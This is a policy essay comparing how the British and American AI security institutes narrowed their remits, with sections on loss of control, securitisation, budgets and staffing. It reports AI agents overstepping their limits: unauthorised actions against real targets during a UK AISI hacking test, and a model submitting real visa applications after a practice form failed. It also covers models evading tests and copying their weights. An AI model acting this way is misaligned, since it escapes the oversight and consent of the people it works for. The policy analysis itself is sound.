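| A hiring model marks applicants down because of their race | Excluded | Excluded |
| A terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen | Included | Included |
| A model resists its operators' attempts to correct it | Included | Unclear |
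| A government uses AI to watch its critics | Unclear | Excluded, except perhaps for adversaries' systems |
| A company uses AI to gain power that nobody can check | Unclear | Unclear |

### Discrimination and a pathogen

Kyle explicitly excluded bias. Lutnick did not mention it. He gave his list of dangers only as examples, but they were examples of national security risks, and few people would count biased hiring as one. The only part of the Department of Commerce statement that might cover bias is a promise to help industry develop voluntary standards, which Lutnick did not expressly limit to security. CAISI could in theory help write a standard for testing hiring software, but the rest of the statement suggests it won't.

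Both remits explicitly cover risks from terrorists. Kyle said in Munich that AI models first reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards.

It is less clear whether a security remit covers accidents, such as a careless scientist following a model's bad advice and letting the same pathogen escape from a laboratory. The outbreak could be just as deadly, and the British government's 2023 definition of AI safety covered accidents as well as deliberate harm. But Kyle wrote about people developing weapons, and many specialists use Lutnick's word, "biosecurity", mainly for deliberate misuse. Either institute would probably study the danger anyway, since testing what a model knows about pathogens is useful whether its user is malicious or careless.

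### Governments and companies that abuse AI

In the press release about the renaming, the UK government promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". A foreign government that used AI to track exiled dissidents in London would arguably fit that description. The institute's role would be much less clear if a British police force used similar tools on protesters. Its criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, which is responsible for the police, and ministers had told the institute not to focus on freedom of speech.

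The American text is more one-sided. CAISI was to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI, a task that could cover a Chinese chatbot secretly reporting what its users said about Beijing. None of its six tasks covers an American agency using an American model to monitor the president's critics.

Neither government mentioned companies gaining unchecked power, and people disagree about whether that is a catastrophic risk. If a company used AI to hack its rivals, both institutes could study the hacking. But a company might also become very powerful legally, for example if the government, the army and most newspapers came to depend on its models. A security institute looking for attackers would find none in that case. The institutes might also be reluctant to investigate, since they need the leading companies' cooperation to get early access to models.

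In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the British minister Narayan (2026) argued that government must protect those who lose out when technology changes "the balance of power in society". He also said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world". He drew his argument from the factory inspectorate, which Britain created in 1833, with only four inspectors at first, because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison with UK AISI is imperfect because factory inspectors enforced the law against mill owners, while the institute has no law to enforce against AI developers.

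### Loss of control in Britain's remit

The British institute's remit includes the risk that a model resists correction. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warned that risks may come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He admitted that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but said the country must not ignore them. In Munich he said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that "it must be avoided at all costs". He told Parliament that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

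Ministers therefore included a danger in the remit while saying openly that they did not know how large it was.

By late 2026 this danger was near the centre of British AI policy. On 29 November UK AISI wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was apparently speeding up development. It considered it "highly uncertain" whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that Burnham wanted other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

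### What counts as a "demonstrable" risk?

The American remit is harder to interpret. Lutnick dropped the Biden administration's references to human oversight and autonomous systems. He told CAISI to focus its national security tests on "demonstrable risks", but did not define the term.

Lutnick probably considered a risk demonstrable if testers could show it in an experiment, for example by getting a model to give a novice accurate instructions for growing a pathogen. A stricter reading would count only risks that have already caused harm, but he gave biosecurity as an example and presumably did not want CAISI to wait until somebody had used AI to start an epidemic. If experimental evidence is enough, loss of control would qualify as soon as a model resisted correction in a laboratory.

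There is a good case for such a rule. CAISI has no power over companies, so it needs evidence that will persuade them, and with few staff it could spend its whole budget on dangers that never materialise. But the rule works badly for dangers that testers cannot demonstrate until it is nearly too late. A model might behave well in tests because it detects that it is being tested, or a danger might appear only in models more capable than any that exist. If CAISI waited for a demonstration in these cases, it would have little time to learn how to detect or prevent the danger.

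UK AISI has since taken almost the opposite approach to the burden of proof from Lutnick, who had told the American institute to concentrate on risks for which there was evidence of danger. In November 2026, the British institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

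Lutnick's statement also treats hidden behaviour as mainly a foreign problem. CAISI was to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, but it was given no specific task of looking for covert behaviour in American ones. Yet an American model might also hide its actions from its developer, or a developer might secretly train a model to favour the company's chief executive. Officials did not exempt American models altogether, since they promised in the introduction to find threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

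### The incidents of 2026

American officials began to fill this gap before the most widely reported incidents. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for advice on securing AI agents through NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It asked about outsiders who trick or tamper with an agent, and also about models that do damage when nobody is attacking them, including models that "pursue misaligned objectives" or exploit the wording of a task to do something its designers did not want. This is close to the usual definition of loss of control, and CAISI described it as a security problem.

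In May NIST held a workshop on AI incidents for more than 400 people. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written by two members of the organisers' staff, presented the work as a response to the AI Action Plan. In November NIST published a report on the discussion, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

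Several incidents then made the danger much easier to demonstrate. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) argued in August that a failure to contain AI agents, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, had exposed deep flaws in leading developers' cybersecurity and in government oversight of AI.

On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. Staff had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. They had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters, so 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. But the incident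 does show that a danger ministers had described as a future one could arise in an institute's own laboratory.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October, which involved no hacking. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy would not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. The harm was trivial, but the model had dealt with an obstacle by taking a real action that nobody had asked for. A more capable model with access to a bank account could do much more damage in the same way.

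### How the American guidance changed

On 16 October 2026 the US institute, by then called CAISSI, published guidance for developers with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and so break rules or controls meant to limit their task or "ensure human oversight". The guidance largely restores the subject that Lutnick left out in 2025.

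The three agencies distinguished control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cyber incidents, in which a computer system is the target. An agent could cause both at once by breaking into another company's network. It could also cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine. If an outside attacker tricked the agent into any of these actions, the agencies would not treat the result primarily as a control incident.

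Much of their advice adapts standard security practice. Developers should give an agent access only to what it needs for its task, limit its internet connections to an approved list, and build ways to stop it quickly. They should also watch for channels through which it could copy its own weights, and expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit mistakes in the security around them. A security approach can therefore deal with a model that resists correction, provided the people in charge treat the model itself as a possible source of harm.

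The agencies also defined a near-miss as a case where no incident happened but one was a foreseeable or imminent risk. This considerably loosens the idea of a demonstrable risk, because developers are meant to learn from incidents that almost happened. But something still has to occur first, and the definition requires the AI to act without instructions. If a company told its AI to design the next model and gradually stopped checking the work, it would have no control incident to report, because the AI would be following instructions. This is close to the danger UK AISI described to Burnham.

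The practices are voluntary, and the remit has not changed. In late November 2026, NIST's mission page for CAISSI still had the phrase "demonstrable risks", followed by the same three examples, though NIST had replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, throughout. In practice, the US institute now works on the risk of a model resisting correction. The remit does not make clear whether this risk is covered, so a later director could drop the subject without rewriting the remit.

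### Securitisation

Securitisation theory, which Ole Wæver, Barry Buzan and other researchers in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s, describes what happens when politicians present an issue as a security threat, meaning a danger to the survival of something people value, such as the state. If the audience accepts this, the government can take the issue out of ordinary politics and justify more secrecy, unusual powers, or a larger role for soldiers and intelligence agencies. The theory is about how governments handle an issue once they have given it that label, whether or not the threat is real. Wæver in particular thought it was usually better to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue about them openly.

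The theory describes quite well who deals with AI risk. In Britain, Kyle brought in the Home Office and the defence laboratory, and by November 2026 the government's website described UK AISI as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In October 2026, the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force, which told developers to disclose incidents immediately. According to Hoefer, the force used its first formal meeting to choose a senior defence official, Emil Michael, to design the reporting process. The NSA (2026), which intercepts foreign communications, promoted the guidance on control incidents to defence contractors as well as AI developers.

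The evidence on openness is mixed. Kyle planned to share some test results only with allies. The Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and that its staff were reporting to the White House (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, November 2026). But UK AISI published an account of its own incident a week after discovering it, and Burnham made the institute's letter to him public. The American agencies marked their guidance as suitable for anyone to share.

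The theory fits least well on emergency powers. Kyle said loss of control must be avoided "at all costs", then assured the same audience that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". A politician who had fully securitised AI would have claimed the power to stop a dangerous model. American officials similarly used the language of national security for advice that companies were free to ignore. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed at the end of November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after an AI system broke out of its limits, though governments were demanding change.

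Treating AI risk as a security issue matters most when the risk is a government watching its critics. Security agencies are often good at finding foreign spies and criminals, but they are poorly placed to investigate their own government's surveillance, since they may be doing it themselves. Moving responsibility for AI risk towards the Home Office or the NSA therefore makes the British and American governments better able to deal with terrorists, but may make them less willing to examine abuse by the state.

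### Two objections to Britain's change

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute both criticised the renaming of UK AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the remit left out too much, while AI Now was more worried about how well UK AISI would do the security work that remained.

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut out any attention to bias, The Independent reported. He thought this could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle through the institute. It was unclear to him whether anyone still planned to deal with them if UK AISI would not. For people who care mostly about growth, he added that inaction could turn the public against AI, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and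 Britain.

In the same report, Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, argued that if the government stopped examining what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms instead of debating them in public. He was concerned more with who decides than with any particular biased output, and the institute could not address that concern just by running more tests.

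Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, discussed defence but not discrimination. She welcomed signs that UK AISI might investigate the risks of using frontier AI for defence, where adversaries could exploit a model's weaknesses or extract sensitive data it had trained on. But she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could give such systems official approval before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships. Ministers had announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the institute's new name.

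A remit can include a risk without anybody examining it properly, as Khlaaf's objection illustrates. UK AISI does not certify models as safe, which partly answers her objection, but a defence ministry could still treat a favourable test result as permission to buy the model.

### Can other agencies cover the rest?

The usual reply to Birtwistle is that one small body cannot study everything, and that other agencies and laws deal with the harms it leaves out. Kyle gave this answer in his written statement, saying his department addressed bias "in other places". Narayan gave a broader version in his October 2026 speech. He described UK AISI as a team of just over a hundred technical experts and spoke of social harms mainly as a matter for legislation and other ministers, citing a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and a planned social media ban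 for children under 16.

This reply is strong in the case of the hiring model. Discrimination in hiring is already illegal, the employer is usually easy to identify, and tests on real job applications reveal more about the harm than tests on a general-purpose model before release. A hundred specialists in frontier AI might well do more good by studying pathogens and agents that escape human control, which few other public bodies can test for. The same reasoning applies in the United States, where regulators had authority over lending and employment long before US AISI existed.

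But the reply works only if somebody checks that the other agencies are doing the work. Kyle's main example was a grant scheme that was about to end, and a year later Narayan told MPs that he knew of no review of how well regulation as a whole dealt with AI. It was therefore fair for Birtwistle to ask whether a plan still existed, even if UK AISI was the wrong body to carry it out.

The reply that other bodies can handle these risks is weakest for abuses of power. Courts and data protection regulators can sometimes stop unlawful surveillance, and competition authorities can act against a company that abuses its dominance. But they mostly consider one complaint or one market at a time, and they would need technical help to judge whether a new model made mass surveillance much cheaper or gave its developer a hidden advantage. UK AISI has the expertise to help them, but Kyle did not ask it to,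 and he named no one else to do so in his letter or his statement to Parliament.

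## Why did the two governments narrow the remits?

The American institute's remit narrowed mainly because a new president took office in January 2025 and many Republicans believed that government work on bias and misinformation amounted to censorship. The British change is harder to explain. Labour ministers had no obvious objection to research on discrimination, and they had run the institute under its old name for seven months. The timing suggests that they wanted to stay on good terms with Washington, but nothing they published proves it.

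There are at least six possible explanations. Several could be true at once, but each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| A change of governing party | The remit changes soon after the new party takes office, in a direction its supporters like |
| Hostility to work on speech and misinformation | Officials attack that work in public and remove it, but leave security testing alone |
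| The wish for growth and AI investment | The change saves companies money or trouble, and other countries that want investment do the same |
| Britain's wish to stay close to Washington | Britain acts after Trump's election and drops things his administration dislikes |
| Industry preference | Companies ask for the change before it happens |
| Growing evidence of dangerous capabilities | New test results come first, and other countries that see them react in a similar way |

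### The Paris summit

Vice President Vance told delegates at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He also said his government would not accept foreign countries "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

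Much of Vance's speech was about free expression. He criticised European rules on "so-called misinformation". He did not object to stopping predators from reaching children online, but thought that stopping adults from reading opinions a government considers false was quite different. He mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias. He also said that hostile governments were using AI to rewrite history, spy on users and censor them, and that the administration would block such efforts.

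Lutnick repeated three of these themes in his statement of June 2025. He complained of censorship, told CAISI to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI, and asked it to resist foreign regulation. The American remit therefore followed a political programme that Vance had set out publicly almost four months earlier.

At the end of the summit, 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but Britain and the United States did not. The Americans had reportedly objected to the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*.

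Britain gave different reasons for refusing to sign. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, including one on sustainability, so it was not simply repeating the American objection. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to identify anything in the text that the government could disagree with. Downing Street insisted that the decision "isn't about the US", though it would probably have said this whether or not it was true.

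### Did Britain follow Washington?

The change of governing party explains little in Britain. Rishi Sunak's Conservatives had created the institute and put bias in its remit. Labour took office in July 2024, left the remit unchanged until February 2025, and then removed bias, which a centre-left party might have been expected to protect. Labour had also planned to regulate AI. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that many people saw the refusal to sign in Paris as a reversal, and that the government then delayed its AI bill indefinitely.

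Vance's speech can hardly have caused the change, although Kyle announced the institute's new name three days later and Meyer concluded that Britain seemed to be "falling into lockstep" with Trump. By 14 February ministers had settled more than governments usually do in three days. They had arranged a joint team with the Home Office and a partnership with the defence laboratory, and had signed the agreement with Anthropic. They had also arranged work with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*.

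But ministers could tell what the new administration wanted before Vance spoke. Trump had won the presidential election in November, which gave them three months to prepare. They also seem to have been adjusting other AI policies to suit him. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were holding back the AI bill until at least the summer to please his administration.

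Trade gave Britain a motive to please the United States. Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign the declaration, partly because it thought this would help British firms keep working with American partners. But all this evidence concerns the bill, the declaration or trade, and Britain could have delayed the bill to please an ally and renamed the institute for another reason.

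The best evidence about the institute itself is the statement that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The 2023 founding paper had not listed freedom of speech, so there was nothing to remove. Infosecurity Magazine took the phrase to mean that the institute would stop protecting free speech. An American official who agreed with Vance would more likely have understood it as a promise not to police speech. The second reading better explains why ministers included the phrase, but it is not conclusive, because the British government also had critics at home who accused it of restricting online speech.

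Vance also distinguished between protecting children and judging adults' opinions, and Kyle's remit similarly included child sexual abuse but excluded freedom of speech. But British ministers did not get their interest in child sexual abuse from Vance, because they had already announced plans earlier in February to ban AI tools designed to make images of it.

Two facts count against the idea that Britain simply copied the United States. Kyle kept loss of control in the remit and called it potentially catastrophic, days after Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name first, while the American institute kept the word until June. If British ministers were trying to please the US government, they were acting on a guess about what it would want.

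### Growth and danger as British motives

Kyle described the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", but it is not obvious how it would do that. The institute had no power to regulate, so its decision to stop studying bias saved companies no money. The wish for growth explains the delayed AI bill much better, because a law could have imposed costs on companies.

The change may still have been a useful signal to investors, who may expect regulation from a government with an AI safety institute and may find "security" less worrying. However, other governments that wanted investment chose differently. In Paris, President Macron also called for less red tape, DW reported, but he argued that regulation was needed for people to trust AI, and France signed the declaration.

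Evidence of dangerous capabilities was also growing. In Munich, Kyle cited models' PhD-level results on chemistry and biology questions. This evidence could well explain why he wanted more work on weapons and crime, and it fits Narayan's later account of the institute's increasing focus on national security. It does not explain why ministers publicly ruled out work on bias, because the institute was doing almost no research on it and dropping it freed very few staff.

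For the same reason, the exclusion caused ministers few problems inside the institute, so even a slight wish to please the US government or reassure investors could have been enough to persuade them.

### Was the change of president enough?

A change of party would explain the timing well in the United States, where Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day in office. But Republicans had not always opposed work on AI safety. Axios wrote in February 2025 that they had once been "game" to make safety a key part of the conversation.

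In 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill to give US AISI a legal basis. In the committee's *Democratic Questions for the Record* (2025), Cantwell described the bill's aims as leadership on AI reliability and transparency, and protection against national security risks. She did not mention discrimination. A Republican government could thus have kept the institute, and perhaps its name, with some support from both parties. Its decision to remove individual rights and synthetic content from the remit therefore needs a more specific explanation than party.

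Lutnick showed few signs of hostility to NIST at his confirmation hearing on 29 January, where he praised its scientists and standards. When Young asked him to commit to supporting NIST's work on voluntary AI standards, Lutnick said he was happy to, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce* (2025).

Meyer contrasted this praise with the staff cuts reported three weeks later. The planned cuts would conflict less with Lutnick's praise if they came from the administration's general drive against probationary employees and not from him. He later kept the institute and put "Standards" in its new name, which is consistent with his remarks.

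Lutnick's written answers were less reassuring. Cantwell asked whether he would support NIST's continued work on standards and on tests for "AI reliability and safety". He replied that NIST should ensure American leadership on AI standards, and that he would work with her on legislation. He did not mention testing or safety. This is weak evidence of his views, because nominees often avoid commitments and he gave vague answers to many other questions.

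The hearing is more informative about China. That week the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed investors, and Cantwell said the news had cut a leading American company's value by $600 billion overnight. Lutnick accused DeepSeek of stealing American technology. He answered "Yes" when Senator Ted Budd asked if he was concerned that the United States was concentrating on regulating its own AI while China took the lead.

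DeepSeek's success was new evidence about capabilities, but the senators worried most that a rival might catch up, and few of them were asking whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. This worry probably explains CAISI's new tasks concerning adversaries' AI better than concerns about bias do.

### The hunt for "misinformation" and "bias"

On 7 March 2025 a conservative legal group, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), sent NIST a request for US AISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The group campaigns on religious freedom, free speech and abortion. It wanted all messages between the institute's staff and members of its research consortium that contained any of these terms:

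- "misinformation", "disinformation" or "malinformation" (usually meaning true information that somebody uses to cause harm);
- "harmful bias";
- any word beginning with "homogeniz";
- "bias" in the same paragraph as a word such as "AI", "model" or "systems".

It also asked for every other document the institute held that contained them. The request covered January 2023 to 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, so it targeted the Biden administration. Almost any technical paper on AI fairness would have matched the search.

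Alliance Defending Freedom said the records concerned the government's "regulation of private AI models", although US AISI could not regulate anyone. It also cited a 2024 House committee report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the federal government of trying to control AI to suppress free speech. The accusation therefore predated Trump's return to office, and many Republicans already knew it when Lutnick repeated it in June, complaining about censorship "under the guise of national security".

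The American change was already under way when the request arrived. Trump had issued his order on ideological bias six weeks earlier, and NIST was already removing "AI fairness" from its agreement with research partners at about the time the letter arrived. The request matters because it shows an organised group treating research on bias as the same subject as government censorship, and looking for evidence in the institute's emails. It does not show what the records contain. Staff who knew about the request might have become more careful about using the word "bias" in writing, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

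Hostility to work on speech explains much of what Lutnick did in June. He removed individual rights and synthetic content from the institute's remit, which critics could associate with policing opinions, and kept the tests for cyber-attacks and weapons. The hostility did not extend to tests of political speech in Chinese models. It also does not explain why he left out human oversight and autonomous AI, since hardly anyone regarded those as censorship. Vance's general impatience with talk of safety explains that better.

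### What companies wanted

Business groups liked the new direction. On 3 March, Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, praised Vance's speech as "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. This praise came after the speech and does not show that the Chamber had asked for the change.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help with the institute's work, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla had not, as Meyer pointed out. Musk then led the cost-cutting drive that threatened the jobs of the institute's staff. That is suspicious, but the drive also affected agencies that had nothing to do with AI.

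The new remits do not seem to have been designed for the convenience of the largest developers. Both governments kept testing models for dangerous abilities, which those developers might have wanted reduced because the results could lead to expensive rules. The changes spared them only an occasional study of bias that might have embarrassed them. OpenAI had wanted the American institute to become a single "front door" for developers, which would have made the institute more important. Vance was openly suspicious of such companies. He said in Paris that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom the regulation would benefit.

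Industry preference is therefore a better explanation for what survived, namely voluntary agreements and a single point of contact, than for what disappeared.

### Did other countries do the same?

Other countries could see the same test results, and most also wanted investment in AI. If the test results or the desire for investment was the main cause, their institutes should have narrowed their remits too.

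At least two countries, Japan and South Korea, still called their bodies AI safety institutes in July 2026, according to the contributor list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Both had good reason to fear American tariffs, as Lutnick had accused them at his hearing of taking advantage of America's "good nature". If fear of offending the Trump administration was enough to make an ally drop the word "safety", Japan and South Korea should have dropped it too, so Britain's decision looks more like a choice than a necessity.

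An institute's remit can narrow even if its name stays the same. The clearest evidence of a broad formal scope comes from Japan and the European Union. In 2024 Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety that included fairness and misinformation. The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, defines the "systemic" risks of general-purpose models to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The EU AI Office helps to enforce the Act. Both texts predate the British and American changes, and they do not prove that the work remained broad. But the AI Office's duties are set by legislation, so no single minister could change them in a speech, as Kyle changed the British institute's remit in Munich.

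The evidence from Singapore is about priorities rather than a remit. Singapore's government organised the May 2026 meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of UK AISI, the EU AI Office and India's information technology ministry, writing in a personal capacity. The agenda covers cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as well as users' mental health, consumer protection and sexual abuse images. It is therefore much broader than Lutnick's list and fairly close to what UK AISI was actually studying.

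The agenda also counts against the idea that growing danger leads to narrower work. By 2026 the evidence of danger was much stronger than when Kyle and Lutnick acted. Casper and Mindermann report that AI had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. The contributors responded by broadening the agenda to include a fourth main area of research, societal resilience, because preventing harm was no longer enough by itself.

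None of the agenda's headings mentions bias or fairness, although the meeting took place in a country with no dispute about "woke" AI. Specialists in frontier AI may regard discrimination as somebody else's subject, as Sunak's government did when it planned the Bletchley summit. That would help to explain why UK AISI's staff stopped working on it long before politicians told them to.

Such joint documents and membership of the international network of institutes do not show whether the institutes in Canada, South Korea, India and Australia kept a broad remit. These four countries therefore cannot count as evidence for or against any of the explanations. Canada, South Korea and Australia belonged to the network under both its old and its new name. India signed the Paris declaration but is not on the network's list of members.

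### The international network drops "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes later changed its name. Ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In their *Mission Statement* (2024), they described themselves as technical organisations that aimed "to advance AI safety". NIST reported that they also announced over $11 million for research on synthetic content and the results of a first joint testing exercise.

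In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a major AI research conference, and confirmed the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change on 9 December and attributed it to the network's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. The AI Security Institute likewise said the network had refocused on the science behind evaluations.

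This is a fair description of the network's work, since its members had tested models together from the start. But it does not explain why the word "safety" was removed, because a network can measure safety. The announcement does not identify who asked for the change.

The network most likely dropped "safety" from its name because two of its most prominent members no longer used the word. Britain's institute had changed its name ten months before the network did, and the American one six months before. By December the American body was CAISI, with instructions to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, and staying in a network of "safety institutes" would have been awkward. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", so no member had to adopt a term that its own government had rejected. All ten founding members, including the United States, were still on the list after the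 change.

### Which explanations survive?

For the United States, the strongest explanation is the change of president combined with hostility to government work on speech. The evidence cannot fully separate the two, because the people hostile to this work took power with the new president. Still, a change of party alone could have had a smaller effect. Some members of Congress from both parties had been ready to rename the institute, so "safety" might have disappeared from its name under a different president. A different president would have been much less likely to remove individual rights from its remit or complain about censorship. Rivalry with China explains most of the new tasks.

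Two explanations remain plausible for Britain: it wanted to stay close to Washington, and it wanted investment. They are hard to tell apart because the investors Britain most wanted were American, and the agreement with Anthropic fits both equally well. Growing evidence of danger explains what was added to the remit, but not why bias was excluded.

Early drafts of Kyle's press release could settle much of this by showing when the sentence about bias and freedom of speech was written. If officials wrote it before November 2024, Trump's victory cannot have caused it. If someone added it to an otherwise complete plan in January or February 2025, the case that Washington influenced the change would be much stronger.

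## Did the narrower remits bring money, support and independence?

The British and American governments narrowed their institutes' remits within four months of each other, but the institutes fared very differently afterwards. By December 2026 UK AISI had more money than before its renaming and close access to leading models, and the prime minister had read its warnings aloud to MPs. The American institute had $10 million a year, the same as in 2024. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing assessments of particular models. However, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to write it into law, and UK AISI had no such bill.

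### Budgets

Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its predecessor, US AISI, had the same amount in 2024, before the AI Action Plan added to CAISI's workload. In November 2026, an Associated Press article on ABC News also gave the figure as $10 million, about an eighth of what Britain spent on its institute.

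That ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million, or very roughly £60 million. Gregory Allen's 2024 estimate was about £50 million, so the budget had probably grown a little, though both figures are too rough to show by how much. Ministers announced a clearer increase on 24 October 2026, with an additional £120 million for UK AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). They did not say how long the money would last, but even spread over five years it would add £24 million a year, about three times the American institute's entire budget.

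| | UK AISI | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About £50 million a year | $10 million a year |
| 2026 | Roughly £60 million a year | Up to $10 million a year |
| Promised or proposed | A further £120 million, period not stated | $20 million a year for 2027–2032, if Congress agrees |

The £120 million was less than a third of a £415 million AI security package. The largest item was £165 million for biosecurity, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and the rest was for cyber defence. Ministers were spending more on protecting the country from AI-assisted attacks than on studying the models.

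In the same announcement, HM Treasury promised £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry. That is more than the American institute's whole budget, and few people would call this harm a security threat. The British government was therefore still willing to pay for work on social harms, although it did not give this work to UK AISI.

In the United States, most of the money was still only proposed. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current budget, for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year in separate spending laws.

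The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called his own figure "insufficient". He proposed an amendment raising it to $100 million a year because CAISI would have too many responsibilities for the smaller sum. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that it was not yet possible to know how much CAISI needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted a higher figure but did not want to damage the bill's chances.

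### Directors and staff

The American institute has struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns started in April 2026 and lasted four days. *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department did not explain why, and The Hill reported that Fall's position was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has since run the institute as well.

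A government can reasonably worry about a tester with ties to one of the companies he tests, because he might go easy on that company or be hard on its rivals. But if The Hill is right, the White House was at least as concerned about Anthropic's dispute with the government. That would make the job hard to fill, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the few companies that build them, and any of those companies could fall out with the president.

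UK AISI has taken the opposite attitude to such people. It says in its recruitment material that it has over 100 technical staff, and advertises that they include senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. US AISI had about a dozen staff in mid-2024. Its successor has since both hired and lost people, and the Associated Press still called it "tiny" in November 2026.

The White House, like CAISI, had a vacant AI post. David Sacks, its adviser on AI, had left in March, and by July the president had not replaced him. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump set up the force in October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. This gave AI more attention at the top of government, but CAISI was left with a part-time head.

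### Access to models

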